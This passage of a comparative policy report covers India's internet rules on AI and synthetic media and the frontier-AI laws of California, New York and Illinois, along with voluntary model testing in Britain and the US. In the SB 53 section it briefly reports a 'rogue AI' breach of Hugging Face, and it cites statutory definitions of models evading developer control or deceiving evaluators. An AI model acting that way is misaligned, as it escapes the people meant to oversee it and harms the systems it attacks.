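In South Korea, too, customers may make the first serious demands. A Korean bank that uses the model to screen loan applicants is offering high-impact AI and needs evidence that someone has assessed the risks. The Hwawoo lawyer advises that companies buying outside AI secure a contractual right to the developer's assessment and supporting documents. A bank can refuse to sign without them, even during the ministry's grace period.

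## India: AI duties written into internet rules

India has one law in Stanford HAI's G20 count but no general AI statute. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) has written India's AI duties into its rules for websites and social media platforms, which it makes under the Information Technology Act of 2000.

### The protection a platform can lose

Section 79 of the Act protects "intermediaries", companies that store or carry other people's content, from liability for what their users post. If someone uploads a defamatory video, the victim can sue that person but normally not the platform. Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026) lists the conditions for this protection. The company must not start the transmission, choose who receives it or modify the content. It must also remove unlawful material after a court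 order or government notice, and follow the rules that the government issues.

Under the last condition, a company that breaks the ministry's IT Rules of 2021 risks losing its section 79 protection, and a court could then hold it responsible for users' posts under ordinary laws on defamation, obscenity or fraud. In July 2021 the government told the Delhi High Court that Twitter had lost its protection because it had not appointed the local officers the rules required. Twitter appointed them within weeks, and in August the government told the court that the company was complying.

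For a platform with hundreds of millions of Indian users, this threat is much larger than a fixed fine. It is also less certain, because the ministry can claim that a company has lost its protection, but a court has to decide whether it has.

### The permission advisory of March 2024

In February 2024 a journalist asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and officials objected to the answer. On 1 March, weeks before a national election, the ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get its explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. The advisory also called for labels on such models, a pop-up warning users about possible errors, and metadata to trace AI-generated content, according to the Internet Governance Project (2024), a research group on internet policy.

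The advisory did not define "under-tested" or explain how to apply for permission. Within days a junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, wrote on social media that it was meant for large platforms, not start-ups, although the text made no such distinction. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India", as IPRMENTLAW (2024) reported.

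The advisory's legal force was doubtful from the start. IAPP notes that advisories are not binding rules under Indian law, and the ministry had not followed the procedure for amending the IT Rules. But the advisory invoked the due-diligence duties in those rules, so a company that ignored it could not be sure of winning in court. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, platforms comply with such advisories to manage risk, even though no provision makes compliance a condition of their protection.

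On 15 March the ministry issued a replacement that dropped the permission requirement and asked for labels instead. *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), by the Indian law firm JSA, attributes the replacement to ambiguities in the first text. According to Saraf and Partners, another law firm, companies could warn users by pop-up or an equivalent method.

Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, sees the quick withdrawal as evidence of agility. Repealing a statute would have taken longer, but for two weeks any company planning to launch a model in India had to decide whether to delay the launch because of a demand that probably had no legal basis. China's regulators also turned a duty to file into something close to a licence, but they began with a formal ministry rule.

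### How a court struck down the fact-check unit

The ministry had already tried to stretch its powers through a formal rule in April 2023, when it amended the IT Rules to cover online statements about the central government's business. A government fact-check unit would identify those that were "fake or false or misleading", and a platform that kept hosting them would risk losing its section 79 protection.

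The stand-up comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and two media associations challenged the amendment in the Bombay High Court. The government promised not to set up the unit in the meantime, and extended that promise 11 times, according to an order of the Supreme Court of India (2024). The two High Court judges disagreed in January 2024. Justice Gautam Patel considered the rule a form of censorship, while Justice Neela Gokhale did not think it would chill free speech. The government set up the unit on 20 March, five days after replacing the AI advisory, and the Supreme Court suspended the unit the next day.

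A third judge, Atul Chandurkar, broke the tie in September 2024 by siding with Patel. BOOM's *Bombay HC Strikes Down Centres Plan For Fact-Check Unit* (2024) reports that Chandurkar found the terms "fake or false or misleading" undefined and vague, and held that the government has no responsibility to ensure that citizens see only correct information. The Bombay High Court recorded the final result in *Kunal Kamra v Union of India* (2024) on 26 September, holding that the rule violated the constitutional rights to equality, free speech and the practice of a trade.

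The court also held that the ministry had exceeded its powers under the Act, which would matter even for a rule that did not affect free speech. Section 79 withdraws protection from a platform that keeps unlawful content up after notice. A false statement about a ministry's budget is not unlawful in itself, so the rule added a condition that Parliament had not approved.

The petitioners had argued that the amendment went beyond section 79 and two clauses of section 87, which lists the subjects on which the government can make rules (MyIndMakers' *Bombay High Court strikes down Centre's bid to establish fact checking unit*). According to Chambers and Partners, the ministry relied on the same two clauses for its 2026 AI rules, so a challenger could use the same argument. The duty to label lawful content is probably more vulnerable to that argument than the bans in the 2026 rules, because much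 of what the bans cover is already unlawful.

### The synthetic-content rules of February 2026

The ministry announced the rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. On 26 February it published a correction, MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), because the text had cited the code of criminal procedure without the penal code.

The rules cover "synthetically generated information", meaning images, video or sound created or altered by computer to show a person or event that people would probably take for real. JSA's *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026) lists the exceptions, which include colour correction, compression, translation and good-faith teaching materials. An obvious cartoon would fall outside the definition. Text also falls outside it unless it produces a false document or electronic record, so most of what a chatbot writes is exempt.

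Suppose a user asks an AI video app for a clip of a famous cricketer recommending a betting site. The app has to use technical measures to prevent this, because the rules ban synthetic content that falsely depicts a real person in a way likely to deceive. They also ban three other kinds:

- sexual, obscene or privacy-invading content, including child abuse material and intimate images without consent;
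- false documents and electronic records;
- content on making or obtaining explosives, arms or ammunition.

If the user instead asks for a realistic wedding of two invented people, the app can make the clip but must label it prominently. Like China's labelling rule, India's requires a mark in the metadata, including an identifier for the tool where technically feasible. The app must not let users remove the label or the metadata mark.

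When the user uploads the clip to a platform with more than five million registered users in India, the platform must ask whether the clip is synthetic, check the answer with software or other technical means, and label the clip if it is synthetic. SCC Online (2026) explains that the platform must do this before the clip goes live. If the platform knowingly allows content that breaks the rules, it counts as having failed in its due diligence.

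The threat of losing section 79 protection works better against a platform that hosts videos than against an app that generates them. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* gives a definition of an intermediary that centres on receiving, storing or sending information for someone else. A video generator makes the content itself, so a court could conclude that its developer never had section 79 protection and could not lose it by leaving off a label. Other laws would still apply to unlawful clips.

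The ministry softened its labelling plans after public comment. The October 2025 draft would have required labels to cover at least 10% of the picture or of the length of an audio clip, and it had no exceptions for good-faith editing. Nasscom, the software industry association, objected that the draft was too broad and hard to carry out. The final text requires only that labels be easy to notice.

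But the final text also cut the time that platforms have to act, which the draft had not mentioned.

| What the platform must do | Earlier limit | Limit since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Comply with a government or police takedown notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Act on a complaint about intimate images or impersonation | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Act on a complaint about certain other sensitive content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
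| Resolve other complaints | 15 days | 7 days |

The three-hour limit applies to any content the authorities consider unlawful, whether or not AI made it. Digital Policy Alert reasonably files the amendment under "content moderation regulation".

### Automated blocking and the Delhi cases

The same amendment requires large platforms to use automated tools to find and block exact copies of anything they have already removed after an official notice (Sinha 2026, *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court*). The rules had previously asked them to "endeavour" to use such tools.

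Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. The company attributes the rise to identical copies, not to more government orders. Between late September and late November, it blocked birthday greetings, wedding invitations and tributes featuring Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition in the lower house of Parliament. On 25 November, an official of the youth wing of Gandhi's party asked the Delhi High Court to strike down the blocking rule. Meta opposed the petition on 3 December, and the court adjourned the case to 18 January. LiveLaw, a legal news site, has brought its own challenge after Instagram removed its videos about Supreme Court hearings.

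If Meta's software blocks posts that are not copies, it goes further than the rule requires, and the government can blame Meta. The rule still gives Meta a legal reason to block too much, and only its users' complaints discourage it. A platform that misses a banned copy risks losing its legal protection, but the amendment confirms that a platform keeps that protection when it removes content under the rules, including with automated tools.

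The notices behind these blocks also have fewer safeguards than the older procedure in section 69A of the Act. The Supreme Court upheld section 69A in 2015 because it required written reasons and gave affected speakers a chance to be heard. Since 2023 the government has let many central and state agencies, including police, send notices under the IT Rules. Agencies sent platforms about 298,000 web addresses between March and July 2026, 82% of them from state authorities. The social media company X challenged the online portal for these notices, but the Karnataka High Court dismissed the case in September 2025.

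Users have had more success against the secrecy of takedown orders. The IT Rules do not require anyone to tell users about an order, but a High Court ruled that natural justice requires it (Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026), published in October). By 2 December the ministry had asked platforms to share the notices with affected users (Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026)). It made this request in an advisory, whose legal force is open to the same doubt as that of the 2024 advisory on AI models.

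### A proposal to make advisories compulsory

A draft rule of 30 March 2026 would remove that doubt by requiring intermediaries to follow the ministry's clarifications, advisories, directions, codes of practice and guidelines, or lose their section 79 protection. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) points out that platforms could previously contest an advisory or delay acting on it without consequence. If the rule had existed in March 2024, a platform that launched an under-tested model without permission would have risked its legal protection.

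The ministry's stated aim is to "strengthen compliance" with its directions, as quoted in Jindal Global University's *Draft Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Second Amendment*. The ministry called the changes "clarificatory and procedural", but the *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* rejects that description. The Global Network Initiative, which campaigns for free expression and privacy, is right, because attaching a legal penalty to every future advisory is a substantial change.

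The main legal objection, made by the Indian digital-rights group SFLC.in, is that advisories are not "law" under the constitution's free-speech article, so the ministry cannot use them to restrict speech. The Act also requires the government to lay its rules before Parliament, which can amend or annul them, and an advisory would skip that step. After the fact-check judgment, the argument has a good chance in court. In August an official said the ministry might bring this rule into force separately from the rest of the draft (Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026)).

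### Why the government prefers rules to a statute

A committee advising the ministry concluded in the India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 that existing laws could deal with many AI risks and that India did not need a separate AI statute for now. The ministry can also act quickly under the existing Act, and it turned the draft on synthetic content into binding rules in less than four months. Officials defend the shorter deadlines by saying that 36 hours was too slow once a post had gone viral (Singh, 2026, *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*).

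Critics reply that this speed reduces scrutiny. Human Rights Watch (2026) quotes the Internet Freedom Foundation, a New Delhi group, which expected the notices under the IT Rules to become "the primary censorship tool" because they involve no hearing, independent review or publication.

The government's argument is strongest for labels. Companies could comment on the draft, the ministry dropped the least workable parts, and it can revise the rest as the technology changes. The argument is much weaker for the three-hour deadline, which affects far more speech and which the public never saw in draft. A statute would not necessarily have been more lenient, but ministers would have had to defend the deadline in Parliament before it took effect.

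The Act also limits what the ministry can do by itself. In November 2026 officials were considering whether to withdraw section 79 protection from platforms whose algorithms rank or promote posts. They told Business Standard that this would require amending the Act, and that consultations would take some time.

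## Which of these rules reach frontier developers

Most AI rules from ministries and regulators govern what an AI service shows its users, or where chips and model files may be sent. Few require the developer of a general model to look for catastrophic dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. In the United States that duty comes from state statutes, so a fair comparison has to include them.

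### California's SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, have yearly revenue above $500 million.

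The law covers the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

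A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it measures and reduces these risks. Even for models that only its own staff use, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. When it releases a model, it must publish the results of its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, compared with an EU maximum of about 3%.

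The company writes the plan it has to follow, so a vague plan is easier to comply with. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues more positively that the law lets companies design their own safeguards while government bodies verify the results, and that it produces evidence for later policy. The critics' account of verification fits the law's text better, because the Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports but the law does not let it inspect a laboratory or order a test.

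SB 53 failed its first serious test because it did not cover OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, as Pho reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Under the law, loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and deception by a model counts only if it materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A California Legislature analysis shows that late amendments limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called the narrowing a mistake. The EU's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches is stricter, if the AI Act covers breaches during testing.

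The compute threshold may also leave out important developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put only three models above 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26, where the EU's extra duties apply but California's do not. SB 53 may cover more companies than this list suggests, because the estimates were made by outsiders and the law also applies to developers that have only started training a large enough model.

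SB 53 does not let an agency correct the threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them. At the start of December 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator introduced another bill to slow AI development with "speed limits", according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

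### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives a regulator more power. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk (2026), so it does not bind any company as of December 2026.

New York's final act uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) lists the main differences from California's law. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and a repeat violation carries a penalty of up to $3 million. An office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will run the system. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*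 (2026) describes the department's powers to make and enforce rules as broad. The department could therefore tighten some duties without another legislative vote, as the European Commission and the South Korean president can under their statutes.

Lawmakers also weakened the act before it applied to anyone. CSIS found that they removed compulsory outside evaluations and whistleblower protections from earlier versions. Illinois kept compulsory outside audits in SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. The law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

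*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument for letting companies draft their own safety plans, but it doesn't explain why California should give them two weeks to report an incident when New York will give them three days.

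### Voluntary testing in Britain and the United States

The United Kingdom has no binding rule for developers of frontier models, although the Labour Party promised one before it won the 2024 election. The government's AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models that companies agree to share. In November 2024, the institute and its American counterpart published the results of a joint test they ran on an Anthropic model before its release. They examined the model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI research, and how well its safeguards held up.

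That test looked for dangers that China's model filing does not examine. But a company in Britain can refuse access, release a model before the testers finish, or ignore their findings. It is fair to say that Britain tests frontier models seriously but does not regulate them.

American federal testing is also voluntary. According to CSIS, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed American institute, has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Federal officials went further on 12 June 2026 with an export-control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The directive did not require Anthropic to test the models.

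### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who made it | Binding in December 2026 | Applies to developers of general models | Before release or during internal use | Catastrophic misuse or loss of control | Penalty so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: generative AI measures and filing | CAC and six other bodies | Yes | Yes, if they serve the public | Before release; internal use exempt | No | Takedowns, mostly reported in totals |
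| China: ethics review | Several regulators | Yes | Yes, if the work poses ethical risks | During research | Not specifically | None known |
| China: export register | Two ministries | Yes; the new catalogue is a draft | Yes, for listed technologies | Before export | Partly | None known |
| US: reports on large training runs | President and Commerce Department | No | Yes, while it lasted | During training | Yes | None |
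| US: chip export rule | BIS | Yes | Mostly chip sellers and cloud companies | No | Indirectly | None known |
| US: designation of Anthropic | Pentagon | Yes, under one statute | One developer | No | No | Loss of Pentagon business |
| California: SB 53 | Legislature | Yes | Yes, above 10^26 | Both | Both | None known |
| New York: RAISE Act | Legislature, with a regulator to add rules | From January 2027 | Yes, above 10^26 | Both | Both | Not yet possible |
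| EU: AI Act duties for models | Parliament and Council, with details from the Commission | Yes | Yes, with extra duties above 10^25 | Before release; internal tests disputed | Both | None |
| Italy: DeepSeek order | Garante | Yes | One developer | After launch | No | Ban on processing Italian users' data |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Assembly and president | Yes, with a grace period on fines | Above 10^26, with two more conditions | Over the model's life | General safety risks | None known |
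| Vietnam: AI law and Decree 142 | Assembly and government | Yes | Yes, as providers of systems | Before use | Not specifically | None known |
| Japan: AI Promotion Act | Diet | No penalties | Duty to cooperate only | No | No | Not possible |
| India: synthetic-content rules | MeitY | Yes | Mainly image, audio and video tools | When a tool makes content | No | None known |
| UK: testing agreements | Government and companies | No | Yes, if they agree | Before release | Both | Not possible |

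No frontier developer has yet paid a fine under any of the rules in the table. The most expensive action so far, the Pentagon's designation, came after a company refused to loosen its safety limits.

### Three rankings

The statute counts in the ranking below come from Stanford HAI's G20 chart. The chart has no bar for the EU or Vietnam, so the ranking counts one statute for each, its general AI law. The count of binding instruments covers national or EU-wide rules that put AI-specific duties on companies, but not orders against a single company. The frontier ranking compares how many developers a duty covers, which dangers it addresses, and what happens to a company that ignores it.

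| Jurisdiction | By statutes | By all binding instruments | By binding frontier duties | Main cause of the moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1st (25) | Joint 2nd (2) | 2nd | Many federal acts put no duty on AI companies; California has a frontier law |
| South Korea | 2nd (17) | Joint 2nd (2) | 3rd | One act and its decree contain the main duties, but few models may qualify |
| Japan | 3rd (10) | Joint 7th (0) | Joint 5th | The main statute has no penalties |
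| United Kingdom | 4th (6) | Joint 7th (0) | Joint 5th | Testing is voluntary |
| China | Joint 5th (1) | 1st (7) | 4th | Ministries write the rules, which mostly concern content and users |
| EU | Joint 5th (1) | Joint 2nd (2) | 1st | A single statute covers general models and their severe risks |
| India | Joint 5th (1) | 6th (1) | Joint 5th | The rules concern synthetic media |
| Vietnam | Joint 5th (1) | Joint 2nd (2) | Joint 5th | Duties depend on a system's use, not its capability |

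China's seven instruments are the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis, generative AI, labels, ethics review and human-like services, plus the export register. The two American instruments are the Take It Down Act and the November 2026 chip rule. Each instrument counts once, whether it is a short ministry rule or the EU's 113-article AI Act, so the gap between seven and two does not measure how strict each government is.

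China leads in national rules, but counting American state laws would almost certainly put the United States first. Stanford HAI describes at least four state laws that bind AI companies: California's SB 53, California's law on companion chatbots, Utah's law on mental health chatbots and Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act. Those four would bring the United States to six, one short of China, and there are many other state AI laws.

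The EU ranks first for rules on frontier developers because its extra duties start at a tenth of California's compute threshold, cover more kinds of harm, and carry much larger fines. California has the clearer rule on internal use. Without the state laws, the United States would fall to the bottom group, since the federal reporting duty is gone and federal testing is voluntary. I rank South Korea third, but with little confidence because its government may not consider any model covered.

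### Two errors about China

Counting statutes badly understates how much China regulates AI. That count puts China level with India, although China's government is the only one in the table that makes companies pass its tests before opening a chatbot to the public.

Counting ministry rules as well fixes that mistake but wrongly makes China look like the leading frontier regulator. Six of its seven instruments concern content, users or research ethics. The seventh, the export register, covers powerful models and tools for malicious code, so China ranks above the bottom group. But the register mainly helps Beijing track technology leaving the country, and a developer can register an export without assessing whether the model is dangerous.

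The ethics review is the best counterexample, because it applies during research and could in principle stop a dangerous project before release. But its extra expert review focuses on AI that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health. If regulators started sending work on hacking or weapons-related abilities to that review, China would deserve a higher place.

Official interest in these dangers is growing. In a May 2026 podcast, ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a guest said the subject was much higher on Beijing's agenda than before but thought the government had not made up its mind. President Xi Jinping then mentioned loss of control in a July speech at the World AI Conference. DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford project's set of expert reactions, called this Xi's first known reference to that risk specifically for AI, but expressed doubt that it showed concern about alignment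 as safety researchers understand it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that a Chinese standards body's guidelines on AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly.

Some Chinese companies are acting on safety without a rule that requires it. In August 2026 Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model, citing safety. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI believed this was a first for a Chinese laboratory, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

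### How long the rules lasted

One reason to give statutes extra weight is that they should outlast rules a minister can withdraw. The cases only partly support this.

| Rule | Form | How long it lasted | What ended or changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: recommendation algorithms | Departmental rule | Since March 2022 | Still in force |
| China: generative AI | Departmental rule | Since August 2023 | Still in force |
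| US: reports on training runs | Executive order | Under 15 months | A new president |
| US: AI Diffusion Rule | Delegated rule | Four months before officials disowned it | A new administration |
| India: permission for AI models | Advisory | Two weeks | The ministry, after criticism |
| India: fact-check unit | Delegated rule | 17 months; the unit operated for a day | A court |
| Italy: fine on OpenAI | Order | From November 2024 to 2026 | A court |
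| Colorado: AI Act | Statute | Apparently never applied in its original form | The legislature |
| EU: duties for high-risk systems | Statute | Not yet in force | Parliament and Council postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California: SB 53 | Statute | Since January 2026 | Still in force |

The two oldest rules still in force are Chinese ministry rules, and the measures on generative AI are officially "interim". The American rules better fit the usual argument that such rules don't last, since both ended when a new president took office.

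Colorado's AI Act shows that a statute can be fragile too. Signed in May 2024, it was among the first state laws against discrimination by algorithms in decisions such as hiring, housing and medical care. In 2025 legislators failed to agree on amendments and instead moved the main deadlines to mid-2026, according to Stanford HAI. Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) lists Colorado among the states that had narrowed or rolled back their laws by July 2026, after President Trump's executive order of December 2025 threatened to withhold federal money. It also lists Texas, but the order is a weaker explanation there because legislators had already cut most private-sector duties from the bill before passing it in 2025.

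A rule's survival seems to depend on who can undo it and whether they want to. Chinese ministry rules have lasted because the same party stays in power and courts cannot annul them. In the United States, a statute has more protection because a president cannot repeal it with a signature. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ban on state AI laws, and SB 53 has survived its first year, though Congress could still override it. Dunne describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, that would turn the approach of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and displace other state law.

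The AI rules that officials based on the Defense Production Act and the Export Control Reform Act did not survive, but the next president can still use both statutes.

### Who regulates more

Claims about Chinese regulation have been part of the American debate for years, and many are wrong in one direction or the other.

In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the AI race would be effectively over if Chinese developers had unrestricted access to data and American companies lost fair use, the copyright exception they rely on for training. In a speech that July, President Trump argued that AI companies could not pay for every article their models learn from and that China was not doing so. Trump may be right about what Chinese companies do in practice, but China's 2023 measures and its filing standard both cover copyright.

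Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China would win the AI race, but he softened the prediction the same day. The newspaper reported that he cited China's cheaper energy and looser regulation, and he complained that American states could produce 50 sets of rules. The claim about looser regulation is wrong for public chatbots, which need clearance in China but not in the United States. It is more plausible for catastrophic risk, although SB 53 had not yet taken effect when he spoke. Nvidia also had an interest in the argument because it opposed American export rules.

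Researchers have generally been more careful. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wrote in July 2023 that China was introducing some of the world's earliest and most detailed AI regulations. The table supports this, since China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes were already in force. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), by Sheehan and Singer, found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, but its evidence was a non-binding framework. In September 2025, Geopolitechs wrote that the CAC was in no hurry to issue binding rules. That was fair for frontier safety, but the companion rules and the ethics measures followed within a year.

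Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reported in May 2026 that many Chinese experts also think China regulates AI more, considering its system fairly comprehensive while the United States lacks even a basic federal framework. Some asked why Washington should lead the conversation on AI safety. The experts are right that Congress has passed no general AI law and that China has more national rules for AI companies. But California had already required large developers to assess the risk of losing control of their models, which China's filing tests do not require.
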